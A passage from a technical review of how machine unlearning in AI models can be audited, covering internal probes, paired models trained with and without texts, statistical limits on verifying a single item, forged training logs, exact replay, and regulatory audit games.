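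The share is also an average, which is a more important limitation for someone who wants a single item removed. One leaking example in a forget set of 200 would change it by half a percentage point, far less than the error on retrained models. Sun and colleagues found that the estimate needed about 200 examples to stabilize, and they acknowledge that SMI is weaker than membership attacks on a single example. They tested SMI only on image classifiers.

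### Traces inside the model

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train two simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize from a language model's internal representations whether a text belongs to the forget set. One probe uses the last hidden layer of the original model, and the other uses the last hidden layer of the unlearned model. Training also pushes the two probes to give the same answers.

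The better the probes do while agreeing with each other, the more information about the forget set the two models share. Goel and colleagues call this shared information "residual knowledge" and information present only in the original model "unlearned knowledge". The table shows their results, in bits, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. RMU is a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the forgotten texts.

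| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

Gradient ascent passed TOFU's usual threshold for forget quality by a wide margin, but it left far more residual knowledge than retraining did. Smaller differences in the table may not mean much. By definition, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to all the information in the original model. Every row uses the same original model, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. With errors of that size, RMU's lead over SimNPO in residual knowledge could easily be noise.

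The probes also identify which texts are in the forget set, rather than what the model has learned about them. They might do this from the authors' names alone, regardless of the model's training data. The retrained model's figure of 0.002 is evidence against this, although such a low figure is surprising, since any language model represents different names differently. Residual knowledge also has some practical meaning. On the Llama models, it correlated with the success of two attacks that undo unlearning at 0.60 and 0.45, while the correlations for a membership attack were 0.41 and 0.24.

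Goel and colleagues also calculate a risk score for each text. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two probes give for the text being in the forget set,

$$\text{risk}=\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|)$$

For a question about one forgotten author's popular book, the probes gave 0.95 and 0.17, so the risk was 0.12. For a question about another author's writing style, they gave 0.92 and 0.85, and the risk was 0.82. These risk scores could help an auditor decide which texts to examine more closely. To treat 0.82 as evidence that unlearning failed, the auditor would also need to know how often a retrained model gets such a score.

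A low score is less informative than a high one, because a simple probe can miss information that a better one would find. The method also requires the original model and access to both models' internals. Goel and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuned models.

### Models trained in pairs

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with pairs of public language models trained in advance. The "standard" model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text. The "perturbed" model was trained on the same text in nearly the same order, plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web text. The main pairs have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

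The table shows how much the AUC of a simple attack that uses only the model's loss depends on the number of copies. The attack was run on the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Book passages | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

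An auditor may therefore not need shadow models to detect a text that appeared 64 times. A text that appeared once is much harder to detect, and private messages may usually appear only once.

Extracting a passage took more copies than measurably changing its loss. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to change the loss significantly, but word-for-word reproduction increased only at 16 copies or more. Extraction also depended on the prompt. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of it could find a missing detail almost every time, but one who knew only the person's name did much worse. Wei and colleagues also found that a model could memorize one fact from a biography and not another, so auditing even a single item may require several tests.

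The pairs provide a target for unlearning, with no further training needed to obtain it. The unlearned model should behave like the standard model on forgotten texts and like the perturbed model on everything else. Wei and colleagues used this target to test three methods on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens: RMU, representation rerouting (which also changes internal representations) and SatImp (which gives tokens different weights in the loss). They took biographies and book passages that had appeared 256 times in the model's training data, put half of them in the forget set and tried to make the model retain the other half.

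None of the three methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. They all made the model forget some of the requested material, but they also damaged its performance on the texts it should have kept and on similar texts it had never seen. Replacing the Wikipedia text in the retain set with the texts that should stay didn't change the general pattern, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

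These results are averages. An auditor could also compare the models text by text, but each pair has only one standard model. Suppose a biography has an average log-probability per token of −2.0 in the unlearned model and −2.3 in the standard one. The unlearned model may have forgotten too little, or another standard model might also have given −2.0. Texts that neither the standard nor the perturbed model trained on offer a rough check. If the two models often differ by 0.3 on those texts, a difference of 0.3 on the biography means little. But they trained on nearly the same data in nearly the same order, so this check probably understates how much independently trained models would differ. Training many more standard models would solve this, but the suite already took about 200,000 GPU hours.

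*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), a later method, came much closer to the Hubble target on average. It trains a model on its own predictions, but removes the memorized token from those where the model gave it a relatively low probability. These tokens are often names or dates. On Hubble's biographies, word overlap with the original text fell from 1.00 to 0.113, close to the standard model's 0.119. The other methods tested left overlap between 0.39 and 0.99. The book passages were a poor test, because overlap was only 0.197 before unlearning, compared with 0.169 in the standard model. Plain gradient ascent did as well on them as SHRED.

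Hu and colleagues checked for side effects on the Hubble models using MMLU, a test of general knowledge. SHRED did not harm performance on MMLU, but the test doesn't measure whether the model also forgot the biographies it should have kept. The three earlier methods had failed to preserve those biographies.

On MUSE's Harry Potter books, two tests of SHRED gave conflicting results. The unlearned model gave correct answers about the removed books an average probability of 0.237, compared with 0.289 for the retrained model, which suggests it had forgotten slightly too much. But its PrivLeak score was −37.9, which means the removed passages still looked too much like training data in a membership attack.

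## Can anyone verify that one item is gone from one model?

An audit that uses hundreds of shadow models tests an unlearning algorithm. If the algorithm passes, the auditor can say that, over many runs, it produces models whose outputs on a photo are similar to those of retrained models. The lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ that Sarmasarkar and colleagues computed are claims of this kind. But the person in the photo wants to know whether the photo's influence is gone from the one model that the company released.

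### One model is one draw

The removal of the same photo can pass an audit in one unlearning run and fail in another. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues used U-LiRA to test 100 models that had unlearned the same photo. U-LiRA misjudged ten of them, even though the membership probability it gave the photo averaged more than 0.9. An auditor who received one of those ten models would have approved a removal that fails in nine runs out of ten.

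The pass would still be informative, because an outsider who ran the same attack on that model would also fail to detect the item. But a different attack might succeed. Because results vary between runs, an operator could also repeat the procedure until a model passes and release that one. If one run in ten passes, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one pass, so an auditor needs to know how many models the operator tried.

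Lanyon and colleagues measured in 2025 where such variation comes from. They trained image classifiers with 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model. For an average over $I$ trained models with $J$ unlearning runs each, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. UNSIR uses noise to damage what a model knows about a class, then repairs the rest. For its accuracy on the forgotten class, the variance between trained models averaged 38.6 squared percentage points, and the variance between unlearning runs on the same model averaged 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model therefore give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten trained models gives 2.5. A 95% confidence interval two points wide would require 184 trained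 models on average for UNSIR, but only one for a method that trains on random labels.

These figures are for removing whole classes, so the spread for a single photo could be larger or smaller. They also describe the uncertainty in an average. Even if an auditor knew UNSIR's average accuracy exactly, a single released model would typically differ from it by about 8 points.

### How many reference models does a claim need?

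Suppose a tester fixes a threshold for one photo and tries it on $n$ reference models that never trained on the photo. The test flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out only the values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5%, which leaves an upper limit of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Reference models, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
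|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

RULI had 30 outputs per photo in each role, U-LiRA had 128 and the unlearning competition had 512. The limits hold only if the tester chose the threshold without looking at these reference models.

The tester can also compare the released model directly with the reference models. If the released model is equivalent to a retrained one, the chance that its logit is higher than all $n$ others is $1/(n+1)$. With 128 reference models, this is about 0.8%, and any smaller probability comes from the fitted curve. Under a Gaussian, about 3 in 100,000 models would have a logit more than four standard deviations above the mean. Under a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about 180 in 100,000 would, even with the same variance. A sample of 128 models would probably contain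 no such logit in either case, so it could not show which probability is right.

An unremarkable logit is also limited evidence of removal, because one output from one model can reveal a large failure but can't rule out a small one. If logits follow $N(0,1)$ in retrained models and $N(2,1)$ in unlearned ones, a logit of 0 is 7.4 times as likely after retraining as after unlearning. But if unlearning leaves a shift of only 0.2, a logit of 0 is 1.02 times as likely after retraining, and even a logit of 3 is only 1.8 times as likely after unlearning.

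### Testing a thousand items

If an auditor tests 1,000 properly removed items at a 1% false-positive rate, about ten will fail on average. The number could be much higher or lower in any particular model, because all the items share its parameters and their errors can occur together. If 30 items fail, perhaps ten are false alarms, but the auditor can't tell which.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 1,000 items, the auditor tests each item at 0.005%. If retrained models follow $N(0,1)$, this raises the threshold from a logit of 2.33 to 3.89. If badly unlearned models follow $N(2,1)$, the test then detects 3% of them instead of 37%. If they follow $N(4,1)$, it detects 54% instead of 95%. Without a fitted curve, testing at 0.005% would take about 20,000 reference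 models.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, say to 10%. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.1\,k/m$, and flags the first $k$ items. With 1,000 items, a single flagged item must have a p-value of 0.0001 or less, but if 50 are flagged, each only has to be at or below 0.005. The usual proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. The 10% applies to the flagged list as a whole, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular person's item is a false alarm.

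Someone who chose one photo in advance and ran one test doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. But running 20 independent tests on that photo, each with a 1% false-positive rate, gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for this means using a stricter threshold, which catches fewer failed removals and so makes a pass less informative. If a test would catch only 3% of failed removals, passing it is almost no evidence that the removal worked.

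### The same parameters from different data

Different data can lead to almost the same parameters, and using more reference models would not answer this objection, which was raised at the start. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) therefore argue, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that only the procedure that produced the parameters can count as unlearning.

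The parameters can coincide because different batches of examples can have almost the same average gradient. If two examples have gradients of 3 and 1, and two others have gradients of 2.5 and 1.5, either pair gives an average of 2 and moves the parameter by the same amount. Now suppose a training log records the parameters $w_t$ and the batch at every step. For each batch that contains the unwanted example, the operator looks for a substitute batch $\tilde x_t$ without it such that

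$$\lVert w_{t+1}-g(w_t,\tilde x_t)\rVert\le\epsilon$$

where $g$ is the training step and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for rounding differences between computers. If the search succeeds at every such step, the altered log describes a plausible way to reach the same final parameters without the example. The model would then count as both trained on the example and not trained on it, and the operator could claim to have unlearned it without changing the model.

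This also undermines the log as evidence. Training logs were first proposed as a way to prove ownership of a model, since a thief would have only the final parameters and would have to invent the whole history. An operator who wants to avoid unlearning already has that history and needs to change only a few steps. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an operator can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, and that outsiders must be able to check this.

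They add that the operator could match the distribution of models by choosing how to sample the substitute batches. But honest retraining draws batches at random, which will not generally produce that distribution. An auditor who runs the training independently can therefore still use shadow models as a meaningful test of an algorithm.

Later work disputes how easy such forgery is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than the errors from honestly repeating a computation, so a verifier with a strict tolerance would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data distribution, that a randomly drawn data point has a vanishingly small chance of working as a substitute unless someone engineered the data. These results mean that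 a forged log is less likely to pass, but a verifier still learns no more from the final parameters alone.

### When the provider is dishonest

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies providers that want to pass a check while keeping what the model learned from the removed data. It considers two kinds of check. In the first, data owners plant examples with a hidden trigger before training, ask for their removal, and test whether the trigger still works. In the second, the provider supplies a record of its retraining, and a verifier repeats the steps.

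They found a strategy that defeats both. The provider retrains on only the retained data but chooses batches whose effect resembles that of the removed data. Repeating the steps reveals no error because the record is genuine, so a stricter tolerance would not help. The record does not show why the provider chose those batches.

This strategy involves a full retraining run, so its main attraction is probably that it produces a more accurate model, rather than that it saves compute. Zhang and colleagues also describe a faster strategy that alters the original record, but it works only against some of the checks.

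A verifier could make this harder by taking the choice of batches away from the provider. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known ways of selecting substitute batches. Its system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the data. The verifier would no longer have to trust the provider's account of the computation, but would still have to know that the provider had declared all its training data and was serving the model named in the proof. Zhang and colleagues assume that a verifier can check which model is being served, since a record of retraining would otherwise be meaningless.

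The output tests described in earlier sections have the same weakness. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, points out that a dishonest provider could fine-tune the final model to pass the checks. An auditor can make this harder by keeping the tests secret, but the provider still knows which items it was supposed to remove.

### Replaying the training

If only the procedure can be verified, an operator could record it from the start. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that logs everything needed to repeat a training run exactly: the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rate and the points at which the parameters change. The system also saves checkpoints of the model during training. A deletion then has three steps:

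1. Find the first training step that used the item, and load the latest checkpoint from before it.
2. Make a copy of the training data without the item.
3. Repeat the rest of the training. Wherever the log lists the item, insert a dummy example with zero weight in the loss.

The dummy keeps every other example in its original place. X also regrouped the remaining examples to close the gaps, which produced a model with different parameters. Both models were trained on the same retained data, so "the retrained model" is ambiguous unless someone specifies the training run.

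X tested the system on three language models. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay removed a random 5% of the records. Every value in the model matched those from a separate run of the same procedure, as did the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that applies each gradient. The two runs shared most of their code, so the match would not reveal a bug that affected both.

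For a single item, this is much stronger evidence than a membership test. If the log is accurate, the item contributed nothing to the parameters after the checkpoint, however strongly the original model had memorized it. The check has no false-positive rate and requires no shadow models. But the guarantee covers only the logged training. X started from models that others had already trained, and if the data for those models included the item, its earlier influence remains. Copies of the item with other identifiers also remain.

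Anyone verifying the removal has to trust the operator's log. X uses digital fingerprints, called hashes, to detect later changes to the files, but notes that they don't protect against an operator who can replace both a file and its recorded hash. An outside party could keep the hashes from the time of training, but it would still need to know that the log was accurate when the operator made it.

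Replay can also take nearly as much compute as the original run. For $m$ items at random positions in a single pass through the data, replay has to repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of the training on average, which is half for one item and 95% for 20. If training makes five passes, a single item first appears halfway through the first pass on average, so replay has to repeat about 90% of the training. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training 3,183. X has shown exact replay only on single GPUs. An operator also can't use the method on a model trained without such a log.

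Outputs may show little about an exact deletion, as one of X's results illustrates. X removed 400 TOFU questions from a model with about 1 billion parameters, then compared its truth ratios on those questions with the original model's. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions, was only 0.015, so someone comparing the two models' answers might have concluded that the operator had done nothing. The resulting model also failed TOFU's forget-quality test, with a p-value of about $4\times10^{-8}$, probably because the benchmark's reference model came from a different training run. X draws no conclusion about forgetting from these scores, since it isn't known how much the original model had learned about the questions.

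### An audit score computed by the provider

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers of language models to be able to give users evidence of a deletion. Their score compares the probability that the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$ give to the requested answer. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a question $x$, the gap is

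$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

An unlearning method counts as auditable if the gap is reliably larger for forgotten items than for retained ones. If it isn't, an extra round of training called GapWiden pushes the gap towards 6 or more on forgotten items and keeps it near 0 on retained ones. A gap of 6 means the unlearned model gives each token, on average, about 1/400 of its original probability.

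This score rises with the size of the change, even when correct removal requires only a small one. If the original model has 99% confidence in an answer and a retrained model would have 98%, the correct gap is 0.01. A correctly unlearned model would look untouched, and GapWiden would make it pass by over-forgetting the item. The score doesn't compare the model with a retrained one, so a large gap can't show whether an item has reached its target.

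Such a large gap could also reveal to outsiders which items the provider had removed. Tiwary and colleagues therefore add a filter called GapVeil. The original model drafts every answer, and the system computes the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and the original model tries again without the rejected words. This worked well on TOFU, but on MUSE's news articles the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues think the score fell because the forgotten and retained articles had so much in common that the filter rejected correct answers about the retained ones.

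With GapVeil, the model that trained on the item is still in use. The audit shows that a second model gives the answer a low probability, which the provider can use to block the answer. This is evidence of suppression, and the user has to trust the provider even for that, because the provider holds both models and computes the score. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the models' parameters might be able to use the gap to extract the data the user wanted deleted.

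### Inspections and fines

Another approach is to make cheating unprofitable. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a game between an operator, who chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and an auditor, who chooses how many tests to run. The operator's choice is the $\varepsilon$ of certified unlearning, where a smaller value means more thorough removal but a less accurate model. If $\eta$ is the share of the data to be deleted and $G$ now stands for a constant that depends on the model, the operator's utility is

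$$u(\varepsilon)=-\frac{G\eta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the loss of utility, and doubling the share of deleted data quadruples it. The auditor can't observe $\varepsilon$ directly. If any test fails, the auditor imposes a fine and orders the operator to unlearn properly.

In this model, the auditor can sometimes run fewer tests when more people ask for deletion, because thorough unlearning becomes more costly and the operator does it less well, which makes violations easier to detect. Lin and colleagues also prove that audits are more cost-effective when the auditor discloses the inspection policy in advance.

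The framework doesn't require the operator to be honest, only to respond to the expected fine. It also requires a competent auditor with enough access to run valid tests. Because one failed test is enough to fail the operator, running more tests makes a false finding more likely. With 100 independent tests at a 1% false-positive rate, a fully compliant operator would fail 63% of the time. Tests on one released model are not independent, though, because they all depend on the same run of training and unlearning.

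The utility formula comes from a bound for strongly convex losses. Neural networks don't have such losses, but Lin and colleagues report that experiments on real data showed the same inverse relationship with $\varepsilon$. Even if the model is right about incentives, it describes only when an operator has reason to choose a small $\varepsilon$ for the forget set as a whole, so it can't be used to prove anything about a particular photo.

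### Legal evidence of erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, and Article 5 requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow the regulation's principles. Neither article mentions trained models or sets a technical test for them, such as a maximum $\varepsilon$ or a false-positive rate. According to Lin and colleagues, data-protection authorities in the EU can inspect AI systems and penalize violations, and the European Data Protection Board is looking into how unlearning could help companies comply with deletion requests. The authorities' inspection powers don't determine what evidence about a model would be sufficient.

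X does not claim that exact replay satisfies Article 17, and notes that the legal meaning of a technical operation depends on its context. After replay, the item may still be in backups, and any checkpoint the original run saved after first using the item comes from a model that trained on it. The log also keeps the item's identifier, which could be personal data if it contains a name. A provider that used GapVeil would find it harder to explain how a record has been erased, because the model trained on that record still drafts every answer.
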